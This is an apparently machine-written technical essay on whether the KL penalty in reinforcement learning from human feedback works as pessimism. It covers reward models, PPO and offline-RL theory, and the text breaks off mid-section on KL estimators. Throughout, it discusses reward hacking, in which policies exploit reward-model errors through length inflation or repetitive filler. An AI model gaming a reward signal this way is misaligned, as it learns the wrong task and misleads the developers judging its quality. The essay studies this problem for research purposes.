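# KL regularisation as a form of pessimism in reinforcement learning from human feedback

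## Reward models, reward hacking and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher under the reward model. The reward model scores some answers wrongly, and hard optimisation tends to find those answers. The usual guard is a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved from a fixed earlier version of itself. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations use this penalty. One justification for it is that it acts as a form of pessimism, since the estimated reward deserves less trust the further the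 language model strays from the data.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Much of the later work starts from the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuning of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked different answers to each of over 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise the fine-tuned model's score under the reward model on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which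 was over a hundred times larger. Training recipes now have many more stages, but these three are still the core of RLHF.

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the fixed model from which we measure the policy's distance, usually the supervised fine-tuned model at the start of the last step. The set-up is simpler than for a robot or a game-player because there is one prompt, one complete response and one score, and in the standard version the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

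The reward model turns a prompt and a response into a single number, r(x, y). Fitting such numbers to human choices requires a rule that links the two, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses with scores r₁ and r₂ it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Under this formula, people pick each of two equally scored responses half the time. They pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over the comparisons. The reward model is normally a language model too, often the fine-tuned one with a small extra layer that outputs the score.

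The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 means nothing on its own. The comparisons also cover only certain responses. Ouyang and colleagues note that most of their comparisons came from the supervised models, with some from models already trained by PPO. For a response unlike anything those models write, the data hardly constrain the score, but the reward model still outputs one, with no estimate of its uncertainty.

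### Reward hacking

The *proxy reward* is the reward model's score, and the *true reward* is the quality the model's makers want it to predict. Nobody can measure true reward directly at the scale of a training run, so experiments often use a larger "gold" reward model instead. *Reward hacking*, or over-optimisation, is a rise in proxy reward while true reward stagnates or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas a policy that hacks its reward has learned the wrong task and may score very well on new prompts.

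Formal definitions are stricter, and they disagree. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant. By that standard practically every useful proxy is hackable, and what matters is which policies training can reach. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and says hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition fits RLHF well, because it lets the proxy be arbitrarily wrong about responses that the base policy almost never gives. It is also lenient, because a run that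 gains a good deal of true reward and then loses half of that gain does not count as hacking, though most practitioners would call it over-optimisation.

The most common way to exploit a reward model is through style, especially response length, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a strong public reward model with a very light KL penalty. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat prompts, its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens (word fragments), while its length-corrected win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. On a second benchmark, which does not correct for length, its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so length may not explain the whole difference. When the team discounted each reward according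 to the answer's relative length, training the same starting model against the same reward model raised its AlpacaEval win rate to 44.1%, with answers of 859 tokens. The reward model's scores therefore contained a useful signal, but much of the effect of optimising them without the discount had been to make answers longer. The result was milder for the larger Qwen3-8B, whose answers also doubled in length but whose corrected win rate rose by about three points.

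Newer reward models still have length biases, but not always in the same direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that Li's team used, on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. All five models showed a length-related bias. The oldest favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, had overcorrected and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Yet training on chat prompts against a reward model from this newer generation nearly tripled the length of Qwen3-4B's answers. Most likely, the error changes with the kind of prompt, in which case correcting one known bias is not a general defence. A penalty on distance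 from the reference policy can be applied without knowing the errors in advance.

### KL divergence

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. In words, draw responses from the policy, take the logarithm of policy probability divided by reference probability for each, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

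Suppose only two answers are possible. The reference gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and the policy gives each 0.5. Answer A contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) = −0.29 and answer B contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.80, so the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.51 nats.

Swapping the two distributions, so that the average is over the reference, gives 0.37. The order matters, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although people in the field often call it one. RLHF puts the policy first, which is known as reverse KL, partly because it is convenient. Training already samples responses from the policy, so estimating the divergence takes only the log-probabilities of those samples under both models.

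The direction of the divergence also determines which changes it penalises most. If the reference probability of B falls from 0.1 to 0.001 while the policy stays at half and half, the divergence in the RLHF direction rises from 0.51 to 2.76 nats, and it grows without limit as B becomes rarer under the reference. In the other direction it can never exceed 0.69 nats. If the reference probability of B stays at 0.1 and the policy drops B altogether, the divergence is 0.11 nats in the RLHF direction and infinite in the other. The RLHF penalty is therefore severe on responses that the reference would hardly ever give and mild on abandoning responses that it does give, as a guard against unfamiliar text should be. The penalty grows slowly, though, because it is logarithmic. Once B is rare in this example, making it ten times rarer adds only about 1.15 nats.

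### The penalised objective and its optimum

RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses from the policy, averaged over prompts. The coefficient β is the price of a nat in reward points. It follows that a β chosen for one reward model means little for another whose scores have a different spread.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and leave x out of the notation. Writing both terms as sums over responses and taking out a factor of −β gives

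J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The sum looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not add up to one over all responses. Call its total Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this back in,

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt).

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π_opt, which is obtained by multiplying the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and normalising.

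For any two responses, the ratio of their probabilities under π_opt equals their ratio under the reference times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). The arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry leaves in the scores cancels out. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) use this property in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* to explain why this kind of training can preserve variety among equally good answers. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. This protection is limited because language models give almost any string some tiny probability, which a high enough score can make large.

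In the two-answer example, if the reward model scores B one point above A, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.11 when β is 10, barely more than the reference did. The probability rises to 0.23 when β is 1 and to more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. The half-and-half policy is optimal when β is about 0.46. Under Bradley–Terry, a one-point lead means that roughly a quarter of people would still choose A. A small β therefore turns a modest predicted preference into near certainty, even when that preference comes from a modest error in the reward model.

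Real training runs show the same trade-off, though less clearly. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran PPO on WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, with a KL coefficient of 0.04. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the reward gain remained when they compared answers of similar length. Tripling the coefficient held the average to 120 tokens, but nearly half of the gain in proxy reward was lost, and the results did slightly worse with simulated judges. On a dialogue dataset, the same change lowered the reward and did not shorten answers (97 tokens against 94). The penalty limits movement away from the reference, which may or may not limit a particular fault such as excess length.

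Removing the penalty can be worse. In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length, then trained with PPO. With a KL penalty, the resulting dialogue model beat the supervised model in 64% of simulated comparisons. Without the penalty (β = 0), it won 51%, despite writing longer answers. They suspect that the penalty had prevented repetitive filler, which is improbable under the reference model. On a set of technical questions, however, the penalty made almost no difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes a similar failure in which a model drifts into degenerate repetition when the reward includes bonuses for surface features such as length or keywords and the KL penalty is weak.

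Some runs omit the penalty. Li and colleagues set β to 0.001 for chat, where a reward model supplied the score, and to zero for mathematics and code, where a checker supplied it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues add that a policy usually stays fairly close to its starting point even without an explicit penalty, because training rarely runs to convergence. For the same reason, an actual run may stop well short of π_opt, the policy that maximises the objective.

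The formula for π_opt depends only on the reference probability, the proxy reward and β. Two responses with the same score and reference probability therefore get the same probability under the optimal policy, even if the reward model was trained on thousands of comparisons close to one and none close to the other. The penalty can allow for sparse data only through the reference probability, which comes from the language model and contains no direct information about where the reward model is accurate. This raises the question of whether such a penalty is a sound way to allow for gaps in the reward model's training data.

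## The argument that distance from the data measures uncertainty

Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm has to choose a policy from a fixed set of past records and cannot try anything new. RLHF against a fixed reward model has much the same limitation. Training can generate any number of responses, but nobody judges them, so all the information about people's preferences comes from comparisons collected earlier.

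### Choosing from fixed data

The usual introduction is a bandit problem, with several options that each give a random reward with an unknown average, and a record of past trials. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that the obvious rule, choosing the option with the highest recorded average, can fail because an option with few trials may look good by chance and displace a well-tested option that is better.

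Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5 and the records contain 1,000 trials of it. Option B gives 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, so its expected reward is 0.3, and the records contain three trials. B looks better than A whenever at least two of its three trials gave 1, which happens 22% of the time. The rule then picks B, the worse option, with an estimated reward of at least 0.67. With nineteen more options like B, the chance that at least one looks better than A rises to 99%. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of many tends to be an overestimate, which decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. A language model has far more possible responses than anyone could compare, so the curse should be severe there.

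A pessimistic rule subtracts a margin of error from each estimate to get a lower confidence bound, then picks the option with the highest bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard margin after n trials is √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where δ is the accepted risk that the estimate is too high by more than the margin. With δ at 5%, the margin is 0.04 for A and 0.71 for B. A's lower bound is then 0.46, and B's is at most 0.29 even if all three trials gave a reward of 1, so the rule picks A. It still picks A from all twenty-one options if we widen the margins so that they hold for every option at once.

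The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces offline learning with this rule. An algorithm that can still experiment should add the margin instead, because it learns by trying uncertain options. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that optimism encourages leaving the current data distribution, while pessimism encourages staying inside it.

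If every estimate is within its margin of the truth, the rule loses at most twice the margin of the best option. The chosen option is worth at least its low estimate, which is at least as high as the best option's low estimate. The best option's low estimate is in turn at most two margins below its true value. By the same reasoning, the rule that takes the highest estimate can lose up to the best option's margin plus the chosen option's margin, and the chosen option may be the one with the least data.

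Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare prove a general version of this in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020). A method that doesn't adjust its estimates for uncertainty needs data that are informative about every policy, whereas a fully pessimistic one needs good data only about some near-optimal policy. But a pessimistic method can miss good options. If B had been worth 0.9, the pessimistic rule would still not have chosen it after three trials.

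### Pessimism about human preferences

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies this reasoning to RLHF. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt x and response y, θ·φ(x, y), and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. In a language model, the features would be the output of the last internal layer, and θ would be the weights of the small extra layer that produces the score. Fitting θ by maximum likelihood is ordinary reward modelling.

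The fitted weights converge to the true ones, but the guarantee is tight for features on which the compared responses often differed and loose for features on which they seldom did. This can make a policy that relies on the fitted weights perform badly. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that picks the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. On the same problem, the shortfall of a pessimistic policy shrinks with high probability in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

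Their pessimistic method takes all the weights that are plausible given the data and judges each policy by the worst of them. This works out as

low estimate = θ̂·d − f √(dᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d).

Here θ̂ is the vector of fitted weights, and d is the average features of the policy's responses minus a baseline. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared pairs differed along each feature, λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite, and f is the size of the plausible set, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate. If many of the pairs differed in politeness and hardly any in length, the penalty is small for a policy whose answers are unusually polite and large for one whose answers are unusually long, regardless of how probable those answers were under the reference policy.

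Zhu and colleagues concede that this calculation may not be feasible when the reward model is a full neural network, and they list substitutes. One is the regularisation in InstructGPT, which they describe as keeping the policy close to the original and within the coverage of its data. They write that their analysis gives such terms a theoretical rationale, but they say this only in a remark, and their theorems concern a penalty calculated from the comparisons themselves. It still has to be shown that KL divergence is an adequate substitute for that penalty.

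### The argument in four premises

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) state the intuition that the KL divergence between a policy and the dataset "can indicate the degree of uncertainty in evaluating the policy". Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. A reward model makes larger errors where comparison data are thin.
2. The reference policy stands for the distribution of those data.
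3. KL divergence from the reference measures how far a policy relies on responses for which the data are thin.
4. Subtracting a multiple of that divergence from the estimated reward gives a suitably low estimate of the true reward.

Xu and colleagues criticise the argument. They call such methods intuition-based and say the penalty is too weak for some policies and too strict for others.

### Thin data and reward errors

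The safest of these claims is that errors grow where data are thin, which follows mathematically in Zhu's linear setting. But thin data and rarity under a language model are different properties. A response that nobody has ever seen may be easy to score if it differs from familiar ones only in ways that the comparisons covered.

Reward models also make errors where data are plentiful. If labellers prefer long answers for the wrong reasons, more comparisons make the reward model more certain of that preference. Disagreement between people also remains however much data is collected. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites an agreement rate of 72% between the annotators who worked on InstructGPT, and points out that such diversity makes it doubtful whether there is a single true reward to estimate. A margin of error based on the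 quantity of data accounts for neither problem. A KL penalty may still limit how far training exploits a widespread bias, but not because distance from the data measures uncertainty.

### The reference policy as a stand-in for the data

The second premise was roughly true for InstructGPT, since most of the compared answers came from the supervised models, but it is not true in general. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the penalty from the requirement that the policy stay close to whatever produced the dataset, then notes that nobody can calculate this distance. The answers in a preference dataset may come from the supervised model, from a stronger model such as GPT-4 or from people, and the probability that this mixture would have produced a given answer is unknown. The supervised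 model is used in place of the mixture because it was trained on part of the same data.

The approximation gets worse when the reward model comes from elsewhere. If a team downloads a public reward model, that model was trained on comparisons somebody else collected, and the answers compared may look nothing like those of the team's own reference policy. Distance from the reference then measures how much training has changed the policy, and only indirectly how far the policy is from the comparisons.

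Even a reference policy trained on the right data can mislead outside them. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots, including a hand that opens a door. Their reference policy was a neural network that imitated expert demonstrations and output a bell curve over possible movements. In situations unlike the demonstrations, where it should have been unsure, the curve narrowed almost to a point. The KL penalty contains the squared gap between the two policies' average movements divided by the reference's variance, so a tenfold narrower curve makes that part of the penalty a hundred times larger. The penalty for departing from the reference was therefore heavy where the reference's predictions were poor. The formula does not carry over to language models, because they choose among tokens,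 but a low reference probability on an unfamiliar prompt may likewise be little more than a bad guess.

### What KL divergence leaves out

Even if the comparisons came from the reference policy, a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient would not shrink as more comparisons were collected, as a margin of error should. The same scores would give the same optimal policy whether they were based on ten comparisons or ten million.

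Buckman and colleagues analysed this difference for offline reinforcement learning in general. They separate "uncertainty-aware" methods, which subtract an estimate of how uncertain each choice is, from "proximal" ones, which penalise distance from the policy that produced the data. The second kind turns out to be a crude case of the first. For a single choice, let u(y) be the uncertainty about option y and u_max the largest value it can take. Then

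E_π[u] ≤ E_data[u] + u_max × TV(π, data),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that the policy has moved. The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, so what remains is a penalty on distance. To get there we had to assume the worst possible uncertainty about everything the policy does more often than the data. A proximal penalty amounts to that assumption.

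In a small grid world, with records from a policy that acted randomly half the time, they increased the dataset from one sample to 200,000. The uncertainty-aware method approached the best possible policy. The proximal method levelled off below it because its penalty remained even when the data left little uncertainty. It still did better than plain imitation, and on simple video games it was often as safe as imitation and performed somewhat better. In one game, Freeway, it barely beat imitation, while a method with no pessimism was nearly perfect in some conditions. Their penalty uses total variation where RLHF uses KL, but the objection applies to any distance that ignores the amount of data.

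In 2020 Buckman and colleagues defended proximal methods as a stopgap, arguing that nobody could yet calculate useful uncertainties for neural networks. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that an ordinary reward model still provides no uncertainty estimates. Ensembles and reward models that output a distribution of scores now provide them, but KL regularisation is practical partly because it requires neither an ensemble nor a distributional reward model.

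A further difficulty is that KL divergence is an average over responses. Training that puts the penalty into the reward subtracts β times each sampled response's own log ratio, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], from that response's score. This log ratio can be negative even though the KL divergence cannot. If the policy gives a response a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.01, the log ratio is log 0.1 ≈ −2.3. With β at 0.1, subtracting the penalty raises the response's score by 0.23.

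Zhai and colleagues consider this a cause of over-optimisation. A well-trained policy gives a bad answer little probability but will occasionally sample it, and when it does, the KL term is a weak penalty or even a bonus. If the reward model also overrates the answer, nothing in the objective discourages it. The danger is limited because the bonus disappears once the policy gives the response as often as the reference does. Until then, the term works as a distance penalty should, by restoring a response the policy has dropped. As a discount for uncertainty, however, it has the wrong sign, because a response does not become better understood when the policy stops giving it.

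When the policy gives a response more probability than the reference does, the log-ratio term penalises it, but the penalty grows slowly. For a response that the reference gives 1% of the time, the log ratio is 2.3 if the policy gives it 10% of the time and 4.6 if the policy always gives it. If all other responses have equal scores, overestimating this one's score by 4.6β is enough to raise it from 1% to about half of the optimal policy's output. The coverage coefficient averages the probability ratio, not its logarithm, so it is much more sensitive to such changes.

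### Whether the penalty gives a useful low estimate

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) sets out what a pessimistic penalty has to achieve: with high probability, it must be at least as large as the estimation error. A KL penalty can meet a version of this condition. The proof starts from an inequality that Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply to reward errors. Let h(y) be the absolute error of the reward model on response y. For any policy and any positive β,

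E_π[h] ≤ β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(h/β)].

The true reward is at least the proxy reward minus the error, so

E_π[true reward] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β log E_ref[exp(h/β)].

The last term depends on the reference and the reward model but not on the policy, so a policy that maximises the usual penalised objective also maximises this lower bound on true reward. In this sense, RLHF with a KL penalty is pessimistic. The comparisons need not come from the reference policy, provided that the reward model's errors on the reference's answers are small enough.

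The difficulty is that nobody can observe the last term. Suppose the reference gives one bad answer with probability one in a million, and the reward model scores that answer 10 when its true reward is 0. Every other answer has a score and a true reward of 1. With β at 1, the last term is only 0.02, and the optimal policy gives the bad answer 0.8% of the time. The bound guarantees a true reward of 0.99, and the policy's actual true reward is slightly higher.

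With β at 0.1, the last term is 8.6. The reference policy, whose true reward is 1, now has a lower bound of −7.6. A policy that always gives the bad answer has a lower bound of 0, which equals its true reward. Training selects for the higher bound, so the trained policy gives the bad answer practically every time. All the bounds are correct, but the one for the good policy is too loose to be useful. Pessimism only helps if the low estimate is reasonably close to the truth for at least one good policy. In this example, the optimal policy switches to the bad answer at a β of about 0.65, but that threshold depends on the size of the error and the rarity of the answer, neither of which a developer knows.

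Developers choose β by trial instead. Buckman and colleagues reject this for offline problems, because testing candidate settings means trying policies in the real world, which isn't allowed in the offline setting. In RLHF, a team can pay people to judge the outputs of several runs. The team then learns where the reward model fails from those new judgements, and uses the penalty only to adjust how far the policy moves from the reference model.

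Wang and colleagues raise a more basic objection. With a suitable coefficient, a KL penalty is equivalent to a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference, and within that limit training still maximises the same faulty proxy. They call KL control a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the reward. The million-to-one example illustrates this even at the safe setting, β = 1. The bad answer is still rare, but its probability has risen about eight thousand times, while that of every good answer has fallen slightly. The responses with the largest proportional increase over the reference are always those with the highest proxy reward. No offline method can discover the true reward of an answer that nobody compared, but one that estimates uncertainty for each response could lower the suspicious answer's score specifically, and so change the ranking.

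### Other reasons for the same penalty

Pessimism is only one explanation of the KL penalty, and the explanations differ on when the penalty can be removed. If its purpose is to guard against errors in the reward model, a team may drop it once the reward model is accurate on any output the policy might produce, or once the reward already includes a discount for uncertainty.

Korbak and colleagues treat the penalty as Bayesian inference. The formula for the optimal policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. A smaller β makes each point of reward count as stronger evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy under any reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse is a fault even if the reward captures human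 preferences perfectly, because we want a language model to produce a range of good answers, so a perfect reward model would not justify removing the penalty.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which simulates reinforcement learning for black-box agents, still uses the Bayesian reading and includes a proof of the equivalence. The Bayesian reading is less useful for understanding reward errors, because it treats every score as equally good evidence. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given in their main argument, and admit that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

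*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes a use for the KL penalty that doesn't depend on reward error. A checker marks each answer right or wrong. With no penalty, every policy that gives only right answers is equally good, including one that always repeats the same answer. With a positive penalty, however small, only one policy is optimal, and as the penalty shrinks towards zero, that policy approaches the original model restricted to right answers. For example, if the original model gives three right answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 and is wrong the rest of the time, their probabilities under the optimal policy approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

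A more practical reason for the penalty is to preserve fluency and earlier skills. A reward for one quality, such as harmlessness or a correct final answer, may not depend on grammar or a language model's other abilities, so training can erode them. Dymetman notes that an objective with no reference to the original model allows such forgetting. This reason overlaps with pessimism, since garbled text is also rare in the reward model's training data, but it still applies when the reward is exact and narrow. A perfect arithmetic checker gives no reason for pessimism, yet training on it could erode the model's French. On this view, the penalty can be dropped when something else protects those skills or nobody needs them. The reference should be the model that has the skills, whatever data the reward model was trained on.

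The last rationale is training stability. PPO estimates how to improve the policy using responses from a slightly older version of it, and the estimate is reliable only for small changes. PPO therefore limits each update, a technique known as a trust region. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the standard PPO objective already includes a stepwise KL term of this kind. But this term limits the distance from the previous version of the policy, and many small steps can lead far from the original. If stability were the only concern, one could remove the penalty towards a fixed reference immediately, as long as the limit on each step remained.

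Recent practice offers a partial test. Wang and colleagues cite two projects from 2025 that trained reasoning models without a KL penalty, one of them using ordinary PPO and rewards based on fixed rules. If the penalty works as pessimism, leaving it out should be safe with such rewards, because a rule that checks answers does not lose accuracy on unusual ones as a learned reward model does. On the Bayesian account, leaving it out should reduce variety, and Dymetman reports growing evidence of such a loss in models trained with automatic checkers. These models become more accurate on a single attempt, but when allowed many attempts they sometimes solve fewer problems than the model they started from. That evidence does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty, since a leading algorithm in this area includes a KL term. Dymetman also argues that, because a real model cannot represent the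 ideal policy exactly, a very small KL coefficient can itself push the model towards a handful of answers.

If a method uses a learned reward model without the KL penalty, it must allow for reward errors in some other way. Wang and colleagues drop the penalty from their method and instead adjust the reward to guard against a certain amount of error in the reward model. They increase that amount in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the reference, reasoning that reward errors typically grow as the policy drifts. Their method therefore still assumes that distance indicates uncertainty.

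## How PPO and best-of-n sampling limit the distance

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward during training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest, so n limits the distance without a penalty or any training. A PPO policy and a best-of-n policy can have the same KL divergence from the reference policy and still differ greatly in how often they give a rare response that the reward model overrates.

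### One PPO training step

PPO needs four models for RLHF: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and a value model, which, as Lambert explains, estimates how good each token was. The policy first writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the finished response, and the reference model calculates the probability it would have given each token. The training code then assigns a reward to every token. In the usual form, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets out, token t receives

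−β [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where y_<t is the part of the response before that token. The last token also receives the reward model's score.

Suppose β is 0.05 and the reward model gives a three-token response a score of 1. The policy gave the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, and the reference gave them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. The log ratios are 0.22, 1.79 and −0.69, so the three rewards are −0.01, −0.09 and 1.03, which total 0.93. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratios add up to the log ratio of the whole response, here log 3.75 = 1.32. The total reward is the score minus β times this log ratio, as in the penalised objective. Spreading the penalty over the tokens doesn't change the total, but it helps the algorithm identify which tokens caused the divergence, in this case mostly the second.

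Next, PPO calculates each token's *advantage*, which measures how much better the outcome was from that token onwards than the value model had predicted. In the simplest version, this is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end, minus the prediction. If the value model predicted 0.80 at the start of our example, the first token has an advantage of 0.13. Because the sum includes later rewards, penalties for later divergence also lower a token's advantage. An ordinary word therefore gets a lower advantage if it leads into text the reference model would hardly ever write.

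Finally, PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. It usually makes several passes over the same batch of responses. To limit each update, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A).

Here A is the advantage, ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the batch, and "clip" moves any value outside the range to the nearer end. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops increasing once the probability of a token with positive advantage has risen by 20%, or that of a token with negative advantage has fallen by 20%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, this version averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for a version with no limit.

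The clip is mathematically close to the KL penalty. Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty between successive versions of the policy, which did slightly worse than clipping (0.74 at best). Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, prove that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a penalty of this kind whose weight varies from sample to sample and jumps at the edge of the permitted range. But unlike the RLHF penalty, the clip applies only to the change since the last batch. It therefore allows thirteen successive updates that each raise a token's probability by 20%, which together multiply that probability by more than ten. Schulman and colleagues call their clipped objective a pessimistic bound, but the pessimism concerns the reuse of old samples, and the clip does not account for errors in the reward.

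### Holding the distance at a target

An early version of the pessimism argument appears in Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise text. One of their reasons for the penalty was to stop the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. They noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β at each step:

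e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

If the divergence is at least 20% above the target, β rises by 2% per step, which doubles it in 35 steps. If the divergence is below the target, β falls. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, in continuations only 24 tokens long. At 10 nats, the policy's responses are, on geometric average, about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

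This controller turns the penalty into a KL budget, which fits the pessimism argument less well. Suppose a policy has made all the real improvements it can by the time it reaches 3 nats. With a target of 6 nats, the controller keeps lowering β until the policy moves further, even if the only gains left come from errors in the reward model. A lower confidence bound would not relax in this way, because its margin depends on the data and not on how far the policy is from a KL target.

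The controller can also react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run with adaptive control drifted far from the reference, after which the KL term grew large enough to dominate and the reward fell. That paper was promoting a rival algorithm, so its PPO baseline may not have been the best possible. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control with a manual limit, discarding any run that finished with a KL divergence above 20 because such runs had tended to hack the reward through repetition.

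*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that by 2024 most of the recent implementations had moved away from adaptive control. Its runs used a fixed β of 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models. Ziegler and colleagues had fixed β at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that Anthropic used a β of 0.001 and saw no significant effect from the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a KL penalty as typical of RLHF, but gives no standard strength.

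The largest of these coefficients is a hundred times the smallest, but they are not directly comparable because reward models' scores differ in spread. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses. The amount of training matters too. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler's team estimated the best reward achievable at each KL divergence. PPO was still well short of it after two million training responses, and longer training closed most of the gap. A KL penalty also doesn't necessarily preserve earlier skills. Ouyang and colleagues used one in InstructGPT, but they also mixed pretraining text into the updates to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks.

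### Estimating the penalty from samples

For 24 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the sum that defines the KL divergence has about 10¹¹³ terms, so training has to estimate it from the responses it samples. Three estimators are common. If s is the reference probability of a sampled response (or token) divided by its policy probability, they are

k1 = −log s, k2 = ½ (log s)², k3 = s − 1 − log s.

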